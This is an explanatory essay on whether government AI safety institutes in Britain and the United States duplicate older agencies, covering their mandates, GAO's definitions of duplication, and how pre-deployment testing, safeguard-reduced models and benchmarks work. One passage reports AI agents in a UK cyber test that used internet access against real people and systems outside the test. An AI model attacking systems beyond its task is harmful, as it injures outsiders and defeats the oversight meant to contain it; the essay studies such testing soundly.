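# Do AI safety institutes duplicate existing agencies and regulators?

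## What AI safety institutes are and what they were set up to do

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and studies their risks, usually without any power to regulate the companies that build them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and several other governments followed within a year. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists possible redundancy with existing institutions, such as standards bodies, among the main complaints about the institutes. Whether that complaint is fair depends largely on what the institutes examine and what governments asked them to do.

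### Frontier models and their safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. A model drops out of the category once newer ones overtake it. Governments adopted a similar definition in the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement from the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The definition, as Araujo and colleagues quote it, covers "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, along with some narrower systems that could cause harm.

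The "general-purpose" part of the definition creates a problem for governments that organise their regulators by industry. A car belongs to one industry, and usually one regulator is responsible for its safety. But the same frontier model can write software for a bank, answer a patient's questions about a drug and help a chemistry student plan an experiment, and other firms build their own products on top of it. A flaw in the model can therefore turn up in many industries at once, and no regulator is clearly responsible for the model itself.

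Some of a model's skills are "dual-use", meaning they can be used for good or harm. A model that finds security holes in software can help engineers fix them, but it can also help criminals exploit them. Developers use safeguards to prevent harmful use. They train the model to refuse certain requests, filter out dangerous questions or answers, and monitor for users who keep trying. These safeguards often leave the underlying skill in place, so testers need to find out both what the model can do and how easily a determined user can get it to do it. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government policy paper that founded the British institute, said that the safeguards of the time could not prevent determined people from misusing AI systems.

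### How the institutes began

The British institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, recalled in a progress report by the UK AI Safety Institute (2024) that the responsible department had a single AI researcher in June 2023. On 26 October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that the country would have an AI Safety Institute. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, described it to a parliamentary committee as a more permanent structure for the taskforce. The institute launched on 2 November, as the Bletchley summit closed.

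The UK AI Safety Institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The UK government gave two reasons why the state should do this itself. First, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Second, tests that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge that, in the government's view, only governments could provide.

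The United States announced its institute a day earlier, on 1 November. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the new body would lead the federal government's work on AI safety and trust, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models", and would support duties that President Biden had given the department in an executive order that week. The department placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement and standards agency, which is one of the older bodies that critics accuse the institute of copying.

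Other countries quickly adopted the model in different forms. Japan set up an institute in February 2024 under its Council for Science, Technology and Innovation. Singapore gave the role to its existing Digital Trust Centre, Canada announced an institute, and France had an AI Evaluation Center that focused more on innovation. Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with such bodies in 2024, but used the label "first wave" only for the British, American and Japanese institutes. These three were technical government bodies responsible for the safety of advanced AI but not for AI in general, and they had no regulatory powers. The European Union, also among the seven, had an AI Office with a much stronger mandate. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco.

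### Changes of name

The US institute was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute until 3 June 2025, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the new center as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The center remained inside NIST and continued to work with the agency's laboratories, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month.

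The US institute's third and current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), seems to have followed from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the change as the start of an "era of super intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that the order applied to all executive departments and agencies, and that some of them still used the old term in December. The institute's new name had already appeared on 12 October in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

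On 14 February 2025 the next government's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI under either name). In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The founding paper had used "AI security" more narrowly, to mean protecting AI systems themselves from attack and theft. The 2023 plans had also included tests for biased outputs and discrimination, but the government now said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (GovInsider, *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, 2025). These changes moved UK AISI's declared interests closer to those of the security services and further from those of regulators who deal with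 unfair treatment.

### What governments asked the institutes to do

The institutes test AI systems, research how to test them, work on guidance and standards, and coordinate with others. Testing is their core activity, and much of their other work supports it.

In its press release of 2 November 2023, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised that the institute would examine frontier models before and after release. The founding paper listed the first priorities for testing. Testers would measure skills that could help someone commit cybercrime, acquire weapons or run a disinformation campaign, and study effects on society such as manipulation, bias and loss of privacy. They would also attack the models' safeguards to find weaknesses, and look for abilities that might let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself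 without help.

The American list covers fewer harms to society but more work on foreign competitors. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US institute leads "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The word "unclassified" leaves room for other agencies to run secret tests. The institute also assesses rival countries' systems, including any hidden backdoors, and compares their capabilities with those of American systems. In 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download.

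Developing test methods is a separate job for the institutes because they had no settled way to test a general-purpose model. The founding paper for UK AISI named one difficulty, an "evaluation-capability gap", in which evaluators underestimate what a system can do. The US institute started with a consortium of outside organisations to develop new evaluation methods, and NIST (2023) called the consortium a core element of the institute. More recently, Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, worked with the US institute to develop DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions published in October 2026. The government chose the subject. The questions are realistic and have ambiguous uses, and the developers keep them private so that models cannot learn the answers in advance. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tried the test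 on roughly 30 frontier models, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly. The results also concern safeguards, because models usually answered questions even when they recognised them as potentially dangerous.

The UK government also gave UK AISI a wider research brief, which was to look for new ways of making AI systems safer and to concentrate on work that academia and industry could not do or were not doing.

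Guidance and standards were a larger part of the job in the United States than in Britain, as one would expect of a body inside NIST. A standard here is an agreed method or specification, such as a way to run a test, that companies can choose to adopt. The Commerce Department's first announcement asked the US institute to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, and for authenticating AI-generated content. The institute's job no longer includes authentication. It is now to work with other parts of NIST on guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving security, and on helping industry with voluntary standards.

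Domestic coordination means connecting developers, ministries and agencies that each have part of the relevant information. The UK government proposed UK AISI as a "trusted intermediary", partly because competition law and commercial secrecy limit what rival AI companies can tell each other. It also wrote in the founding paper that the institute would work with existing organisations "to avoid duplication", so duplication was a concern from the start. The American institute has a more specific assignment, which is to serve as industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and to develop evaluation methods with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies.

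The two institutes agreed to work together from the first week. The US institute now also has the task of representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is closer to trade diplomacy than to testing.

### Partners of the developers, without a veto

The UK government said that its institute "is not a regulator". UK AISI would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. Its evaluations do not give models a pass or fail. If its testers find a serious weakness, they can tell the developer and the government, but they cannot block the model's release.

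Testers also see only what developers agree to show them. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* recorded that 11 countries and the leading frontier companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed at Bletchley to collaborate on safety evaluations. The companies had already pledged priority access to the earlier taskforce, but the institute's founding paper could promise only to seek the same. The US institute also works through voluntary agreements. The executive order of June 2026 asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

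*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, contrasts the US institute with the car safety regulator. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national vehicle standards. The US institute can run equivalent tests on AI models if developers give it access, but it cannot set binding standards.

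The US institute also lacked a firm footing in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that, as of late June 2026, a bill to put the institute into statute had got as far as approval by the House science committee. Until such a bill passes, the institute rests largely on executive decisions, which helps explain how a commerce secretary could recast it by announcement.

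The EU's AI Office is the main exception. It regulates the AI market across the Union but also has a safety unit and evaluates general-purpose models, so Araujo and colleagues treated it as a regulator that does an institute's work as a secondary role.

### The older bodies

The dispute involves four kinds of existing body. Standards agencies, such as NIST in the United States, develop measurement methods and technical specifications for industry. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page last updated in September 2026, shows that the agency's AI programme extends well beyond the institute. The programme has its own research, testing and guidelines, and an AI Risk Management Framework, which is a voluntary guide to handling the risks of AI.

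Security agencies protect a country against attack by hackers, foreign states or people with weapons of mass destruction. The US institute chairs a taskforce that includes several of them. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories among the taskforce's first members.

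Sectoral regulators have legal power over one industry or type of product. The highway safety agency regulates cars, for example, and other agencies regulate medicines or aircraft. Consumer-protection authorities, such as the US Federal Trade Commission, cover most industries and can act against companies that deceive their customers or treat them unfairly.

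## The duplication argument and what it has to prove

Critics who call AI safety institutes redundant seldom set out their reasoning in full. Written as a series of steps, it runs like this:

1. The institutes carry out certain tasks, chiefly testing frontier models and their safeguards, developing test methods and writing guidance.
2. Existing bodies already carried out those tasks, or could readily have taken them on.
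3. A second body costs more than its benefits justify.
4. Governments should therefore fold the institutes into existing bodies or close them.

People mostly agree about what the institutes do. They disagree about steps 2 and 3, and step 2 joins two different claims with the word "or". Those who make the duplication argument often add another claim about existing law.

### Three versions of the argument

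The strong version of the duplication argument is that an existing body was already doing the institute's work. If a weapons laboratory had been measuring in 2023 whether new chatbots could help someone make a nerve agent, and an institute then began measuring the same thing for the same officials, the government would have paid twice for the same answer. To prove this kind of duplication, a critic has to name the tests the existing body ran, the models it tested and the dates. Showing that the laboratory had long experience with chemical weapons would not be enough, because it could have that experience without ever having tested a chatbot.

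The weaker version of the argument is that an existing agency could readily have been given the work. Critics who make it accept that nobody was doing the job and, usually, that somebody should have been. Their argument shows that the government had another option in 2023, not that the institute duplicates an agency, and they still have to argue that this option was cheaper or better. The agency could not readily have taken on the work if it had to hire the same specialists, negotiate the same access to unreleased models and write the same tests, because it would then have been building much the same institute itself.

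The legal version of the argument is that existing law already covers the harms. Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses a chatbot, and a company that lies about an AI product breaks consumer law as it would with any other product. This is a serious objection to new offences or a new regulator. It is weaker against a body that makes no rules, because a law against computer intrusion does not show whether a particular model can break into a computer. To extend the argument to the institutes, a critic has to add another claim, such as a prediction that government testing will lead to government control.

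### Who makes these claims

Critics rarely claim explicitly that the US institute duplicates another agency. Those who say existing arrangements suffice are mostly arguing against new regulation, and the institute's harshest opponents have objected to its politics or its legal basis.

The legal version has the clearest advocates. In March 2025 the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government, submitted comments on the Trump administration's planned AI Action Plan, advising the administration to enforce existing laws as problems arose. It wrote that "there is no need to develop an entirely new regulatory superstructure" when the government already had product recalls, civil rights law and the law against unfair and deceptive practices, and injured people could go to court. It was milder about the AI safety institute itself, complaining that the Biden administration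 had created it without authority from Congress. It wanted Congress to settle the institute's powers and keep NIST's approach voluntary.

The previous year, the R Street Institute's *The Hickenlooper AI Auditing Bill* had even praised a Senate bill to authorise the AI safety institute, along with three related bills, because they "build on an existing agency" and do not create new bureaucracies. It treated the institute as part of NIST, so the question of a rival body hardly arose. It warned that NIST might drift into "backdoor AI regulation".

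The Reason Foundation's *Best practices for development of a federal artificial intelligence action plan*, another response to the 2025 consultation, does use the word "duplicative", but to describe regulations. The foundation wanted agencies to explain how current laws apply to AI before they wrote new ones. Its comment cites NIST's voluntary frameworks with approval and does not mention the institute. A coalition letter from Americans for Prosperity (2026) used similar reasoning to argue that Congress should temporarily override state laws while "existing laws and federal agencies continue to apply".

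One response to the consultation did propose folding the institute into an older body, but for other reasons. Chilson and Smith (2025) wrote *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* for the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. They asked the government to rename the body the AI Standards Institute, depoliticise it and integrate it "back into NIST's general structure". They argued that standards bodies suffer when they have to make "controversial policy decisions better suited to elected officials". This argument does not depend on NIST having tested frontier models before. The institute already sat inside NIST, so the change would have ended its separate status but kept it in the same agency.

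Chilson and Smith do worry about overlap between regulators. They observe that nearly every agency has some legal basis for regulating AI, and they want the regulators of medical devices and cars to keep to applications in their own industries, so that developers of general-purpose models do not face "overlapping agency jurisdiction". This is part of their broader argument for regulating the uses of AI instead of the models. The institute has no jurisdiction over anyone, so it does not add to the overlap they describe.

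In July 2025, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, objected to the institute's purpose. He said the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into "a safety model evaluation agency", according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*. He wanted NIST to return to standards and measurement science, after which industry could run the evaluations. His complaint assumes that testing models for safety was new to NIST, which is nearly the opposite of saying that NIST already did it.

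The 2024 Senate debate was also about politics. MeriTalk reported that Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, attacked the bill for writing into law "a radical AI Safety Institute run by White House political officials" and large technology companies. Cruz also disliked NIST's attention to misinformation and bias. The committee still approved the bill by voice vote. That October, ITI and ARI (2024), a technology trade association and an advocacy group, urged Congress to finish the legislation and fund the institute for research and pre-deployment testing.

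Paul Winfree, a former budget official in the first Trump administration, wanted Congress to refuse. He argued in National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* that Congress had never authorised the institute, that it was running on $10 million diverted from a fund for upgrading government technology, and that the largest AI companies were choosing their own regulator. His remedy resembles the last step of the duplication argument, but his complaints would still apply even if no other agency did the institute's work.

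People who want to keep the institute have raised the concern about duplication most directly. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which would put the institute into statute, would require the director to ensure "no unnecessary duplication" with NIST's other AI work. That clause does not cover the security agencies, which the director would only have to consult. The amendment would also bring the institute's work closer to theirs by letting it run classified as well as unclassified evaluations.

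The committee approved the bill unanimously, and the debate Roll Call described was about money. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the proposed $20 million a year "insufficient" for everything the institute would have to do. The clause about NIST had a plausible basis. According to a summary by the Senate Commerce Committee, the 2024 bill would have had the institute help prepare versions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for particular industries, so two parts of NIST would have worked on the same guide.

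The weaker version also has supporters, though they have not used it against the institute. One proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would have existing federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess frontier models for the security agencies. These centres have experience with AI and cybersecurity, know the agencies and take no money from the developers. However, an extra assessor would add time and cost, according to the proposal.

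Yet the same organisation, the Federation of American Scientists, wrote in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* that "no existing federal institution combines the flexibility, scale, and technical depth needed" for the government's AI work. It was arguing for a new laboratory, so it had a reason to find existing institutions inadequate. The two proposals differ in scope, but both depend on how much existing centres could do without a large expansion.

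### What defenders reply

Defenders of the institutes generally argue that governments need to test frontier models themselves, and that a technical body without regulatory powers suits the job. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues that companies racing to release models may neglect protections. It adds that "only a government agency has the convening power" to get companies, academics and officials to agree on which risks to measure and how. Good developers already test their own models, but a voluntary centre would let outside experts check the results.

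Brookings cites NIST's work on facial recognition as a precedent. Since 2017 NIST has tested algorithms that developers submit voluntarily and ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds, so buyers can compare products. The precedent supports having the government test AI, and having NIST do it. But NIST did this work without a separate safety institute, so someone who holds the weaker version of the duplication argument could cite it too.

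Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who opposed much of the Biden administration's approach, replied more directly in early 2025. The new administration had just suggested that agencies consider dismissing recently hired staff, who included nearly everyone at the institute. Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* that the government must be able to judge whether frontier models could help malicious people cause a catastrophe, and that the institute already did this. If the administration closed it, officials would have to rebuild the capability elsewhere without a gap, and Ball saw no point in going to that trouble "to replicate an existing governmental function".

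This reverses the duplication argument, because by then the institute was itself an existing body. Ball also thought critics had confused the institute with its parent, NIST. The work on bias and misinformation was in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, while the institute's staff mostly cared about catastrophic risks. That is some evidence that the two were not doing the same thing. But Ball's reasoning does not settle whether the government should have created a separate institute in 2023, because it starts from expertise the institute had already gathered.

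In the Hyperdimensional essay, Ball also answers the legal version of the duplication argument. He agrees that most of the harms policymakers fear are already unlawful, but imagines a hospital that wants AI to update its patient records. In its guidance, the state regulator tells the hospital, in effect, to do a good job and to write a report about how it will do so, but neither knows what a good job would be. Ball's solution is better measurement. The institute could supply this by publishing tools and guidelines that others use to build tests, and its work would then complement existing law.

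By 2026, at least one opponent of heavy regulation counted the institute among the government's existing tools. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that the government did not need a licensing system for AI. He cited NIST's voluntary guidelines and the institute's testing agreements with developers, and wrote that "all these tools are already available to policymakers".

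### Fragmentation, overlap and duplication

None of these arguments can be settled without some agreement on what counts as the same work. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has had a legal duty since 2010 to report each year on programmes with duplicative goals or activities. GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), a guide for people who conduct such reviews, distinguishes three conditions:

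- Fragmentation exists when more than one agency, or more than one organisation within an agency, works in the same broad area of national need and there are opportunities to improve the service.
- Overlap exists when several agencies or programmes have similar goals, use similar activities to reach them or serve similar users.
- Duplication exists when two or more agencies or programmes engage in the same activities or provide the same services to the same users.

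The definitions apply within agencies as well as between them, so they cover the US institute and the rest of NIST. GAO places the three conditions on a continuum, because fragmentation and overlap can be early signs of duplication. It also cautions that the definitions do not show whether the effects are good or bad, since a large or complex task may need several agencies. Reviewers therefore have to assess separately how the arrangement affects the programmes' operation, results and cost-effectiveness before they recommend a change.

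Proving duplication would therefore establish step 2 of the argument but leave step 3 open. Closing the US institute would directly save little by federal standards, since Congress appropriated at most $10 million for it in fiscal 2026. A critic would have a stronger case by pointing to burdens outside the institute's budget, such as agencies competing for the same few specialists or developers preparing one model for two sets of testers. Those burdens would have to be weighed against the theoretical benefit of a second, independent check.

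The answer also depends on how broadly a reviewer describes the work. In 2012 GAO counted 209 federal programmes for science and technology education at 13 agencies. The following year, a government committee using other criteria counted 252 at 11 agencies. In AI testing, dozens of agencies overlap if the activity is "evaluating AI", but perhaps only one or two do if it is "measuring whether an unreleased model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus". A reviewer could choose either description to get the result they want, so a fair comparison has to specify the model, the skill, the method and the user.

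### Two agencies that test for hacking

Suppose a civilian measurement agency and a defence agency both want to know how well a new model can break into computers. Each gives the model a program with a flaw and asks it to find the flaw and write code to exploit it. The civilian agency publishes the score so that businesses can compare the model with other models. The defence agency keeps its score secret and uses it to decide which military networks to protect first.

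Both agencies serve the same broad need, protection against computer attacks. Their work is fragmented in GAO's sense if they could serve that need better, for example by sharing their findings. It also overlaps, because their activities are similar.

Duplication is harder to judge. The two agencies provide different services to different users, since one publishes a comparison for businesses and the other gives military planners a list of priorities. But GAO's definition also includes agencies that "are engaged in the same activities", and running an identical test twice on the same model could qualify. The agencies duplicate each other's work when both build the flawed program and run the model on it, but not when the defence agency compares the result with secret information about its own networks. Sharing the test would remove only the repeated work, whereas closing either agency would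 also end a service the other doesn't provide.

Whether two agencies duplicate each other can change when their users change, even if their tests stay the same. If the defence agency starts sending its results to the model's developer, and the civilian agency does too, both then provide the same service to the same user. The same is true if the civilian agency stops publishing and reports only to military planners.

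The United States came close to this example in June 2026. Executive Order 14409 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber skills of advanced models. The US institute had published comparisons of Chinese and American models and reported security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In a letter, Republican Senator Ted Budd treated the two kinds of work as complementary (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise in cybersecurity but asked the White House to let the institute work alongside other agencies and publish its research where possible, because companies and outside researchers use it.

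In GAO's terms, Budd was describing overlap with largely different users. But the order also lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. If the NSA shares them widely, it will serve some of the same people as the institute.

### Mandate, power, capacity and performance

GAO's definitions compare what agencies do. The claim that an existing body "could have done" the work raises further questions, and people often answer one of them as though it settled the rest. Four need separate answers:

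- Mandate: has a law or a superior assigned the task to the agency?
- Power: can the agency compel others, for instance by demanding access to a model or stopping its sale?
- Capacity: does it have the people, computers, methods and security clearances?
- Performance: has it done the task?

Someone who says that a consumer-protection authority "already deals with AI" might mean that it is responsible for policing deceptive claims about AI products, or that it can sue the companies that make those products. Both could be true even if its staff had never tested a frontier model and were unable to do so.

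The US institute shows that a body can have some of the four and lack others. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) reports that many people regard its technical staff as among the best in Washington, but that neither federal officials nor AI companies have any legal duty to listen to them. UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. In documents published with several of their 2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic credit UK AISI with finding multiple vulnerabilities and list none from the US institute. Published credits are an incomplete measure of performance, especially for a body that the administration had stopped from publishing its own assessments, but they suggest that talent alone does not guarantee results.

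Each version of the duplication argument has to prove something different. The strong version requires performance, meaning that another body had tested comparable models for comparable purposes. The weaker version requires that another body had the capacity to do so or could acquire it cheaply; a missing mandate is less of an obstacle where a minister or president can assign the task by order. The legal version usually establishes only that another body had the mandate and power.

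In the hacking example, the defence agency might have had hundreds of skilled hackers and a decades-old duty to protect networks, but not have tested any language models before the civilian agency did. The strong version of the argument would then fail, though the weaker one might succeed if those hackers could quickly learn to test models.

Regulatory power can also make testing harder. The House Science Committee text would bar any federal, state, local or tribal government from using what developers give the institute to regulate those developers. The clause suggests that its drafters expect companies to share less with a body that might punish them. A regulator that took over voluntary testing would have to overcome the same reluctance or get a legal right to demand access.

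### The date of comparison

An agency's answers to these questions can change within a year or two. The order of June 2026 gave the NSA and its partners an explicit duty to benchmark frontier models, but it doesn't show what those agencies were doing in November 2023, when the US institute began.

The institute may have helped other agencies acquire the skills that now make it look redundant. It chairs a taskforce where security agencies join in research and testing, and the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. If one of those agencies learned to test frontier models there and later did so alone, its new skill would be weak evidence that the institute had been unnecessary from the start, though it could still be a good reason to give that agency the work now.

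Ball's reply to the critics also weakens as other agencies improve. In early 2025, closing the institute would have meant replacing scarce expertise in a hurry, but replacing it becomes easier once another agency has working tests and access to the models. The case for the institute can also grow stronger if an older agency loses its specialists or turns to other work. Whether a government was right to create an institute therefore depends on what other bodies had done, or could quickly have done, by late 2023, while whether it should keep the institute depends on what each body can do today.

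## What pre-deployment testing of a frontier model involves

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it to the public. The duplication argument depends mainly on this function. The tester needs good questions, a lot of computing power, and an AI company willing to hand over an unreleased model, often in a more dangerous form than the company will sell. This kind of cooperation is hard to transfer from one agency to another.

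### The agreement with the developer

Neither the US institute nor UK AISI can require a developer to provide a model, so testing starts with a negotiated agreement. The US institute announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. UK AISI says that by February 2024 it had begun testing models before their release, and in April the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. They published joint pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

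The US institute signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, having renegotiated its earlier agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover evaluation before and after release, as well as joint research. They also allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. UK AISI announced its own partnership with Microsoft on the same day. Microsoft said in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that combining government expertise with its own experience of running AI systems would help both sides anticipate risks to national security and public safety.

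An agreement requires lawyers and officials more than computers, but above all the developer must trust the tester not to leak its trade secrets. The software industry seems to trust the US institute with them. In Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, an executive of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, called the institute "the right institutional home within government" for this work. That is some evidence that a different agency would have had more trouble getting access, although companies have an obvious reason to prefer a tester with no power over them.

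### Access before release

Testers have little time once a model arrives. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a private organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, gives the dates for one OpenAI model. SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio got access.

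A government tester working to a similar timetable would need its staff, tests and computers in place before the model arrived. This matters for the weaker version of the duplication argument, because an agency that began recruiting specialists only when a developer offered it a model would miss the release date. Even the month of access that the June 2026 executive order requests would not help much. The agency could build a team in advance, but it would then have to pay for that team between models, as an institute does.

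### Versions with fewer safeguards

A model has two main layers of safeguards. The model itself is trained to refuse harmful requests, and separate programs called classifiers block harmful questions and answers. Testing only the public version shows what an ordinary user can get out of the model, so a tester has to remove the safeguards to learn what it is able to do.

OpenAI gave SecureBio a version with its biological classifiers switched off, another with neither layer of biological protection, and others with the full safeguards that the public would get. NIST reported that developers also "frequently" give the US institute models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. Testing models with weaker safeguards is useful because users sometimes find ways round a classifier, and developers may turn one off for customers they trust.

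An unprotected model is also dangerous to keep, as UK AISI found in 2026. During a cyber test, it gave AI agents (models that can act through software tools) internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents used that access against real people and systems outside the test. The institute disclosed the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made before it resumed most of its testing around the end of September. It tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reconsidered their design.

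The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped with those repairs. A critic of the institutes could fairly point out that NCSC had security skills the specialist tester lacked. But it used those skills to help secure another organisation's tests of AI models, not to run such tests itself.

### Choosing what to test

Testers can't examine everything a general-purpose model might do, so someone has to decide which harms matter most. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends measuring how much risk a model adds beyond the tools an attacker already has. The tester specifies a harmful outcome, the kind of person who might attempt it and the obstacle in that person's way, then checks whether the model makes the attempt faster, larger, more reliable, easier to hide or less dependent on expertise. For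 example, a model might add a great deal of risk by working out why an experiment failed, but it adds little by repeating a textbook's account of a toxin to someone who owns the textbook.

To choose well, testers need to know about real attackers, and some of that knowledge is secret. This gives weapons and intelligence agencies an advantage, and some run their own classified tests. Building a test takes different skills, which a government can get from outside. An executive at Scale AI told FedScoop that in the partnership that produced the DualChem chemistry benchmark, the government contributed its knowledge of different risks and its ability to bring people together, while Scale had the capacity to build good evaluations.

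The two institutes differ in what they study. Besides cyber and biological threats, UK AISI has studied fraud, political persuasion and whether chatbots admit to being AI when users ask. The US institute also measures general abilities, such as mathematics, because it compares American and Chinese models.

### Automated tests

Much of the testing is automatic. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a tester can run one model after another through it. In April 2026 the US institute ran benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that was already public. The same method works on an unreleased model.

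The US institute, then called CAISI, tested a DeepSeek model on nine benchmarks in five areas: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026). It committed to the list in advance so that it could not pick the benchmarks with the most striking results. The cyber benchmark drew on 285 difficult hacking puzzles. Two benchmarks used material that the institute considered safe from leaking into a model's training, including a software test that its own staff had built. The institute ran the model on cloud computers with advanced Nvidia chips, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

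To combine the results, the institute borrowed a technique from school examinations called item response theory. The technique treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

When a model's capability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, the model has a one-half chance of solving the task. A statistical fit finds the values of θ and δ that best match all the right and wrong answers, and the institute converts each θ into a rating like a chess player's. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times DeepSeek's.

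The institute concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures had put the model level with American models only two months old. Much of the difference came from the choice of benchmarks, since the model did worse on several that DeepSeek had not reported. This supports outside testing, though not necessarily by a government.

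UK AISI also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. In July 2026 it published a comparison in which that model and the Chinese GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. This is compatible with the US institute's finding, because UK AISI tested only cyber skills, which made up one fifth of the US institute's weighting. Still, two allied governments tested the same public model within about three months. In GAO's terms this is at least overlap, but between two institutes rather than between an institute and an older agency.

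The institutes have also shared work. The US institute tested agents with Inspect, software that UK AISI has given away since 2024. In July 2026 the two jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model has to break into. The range, which UK AISI developed and named "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps with their outer safeguards off.

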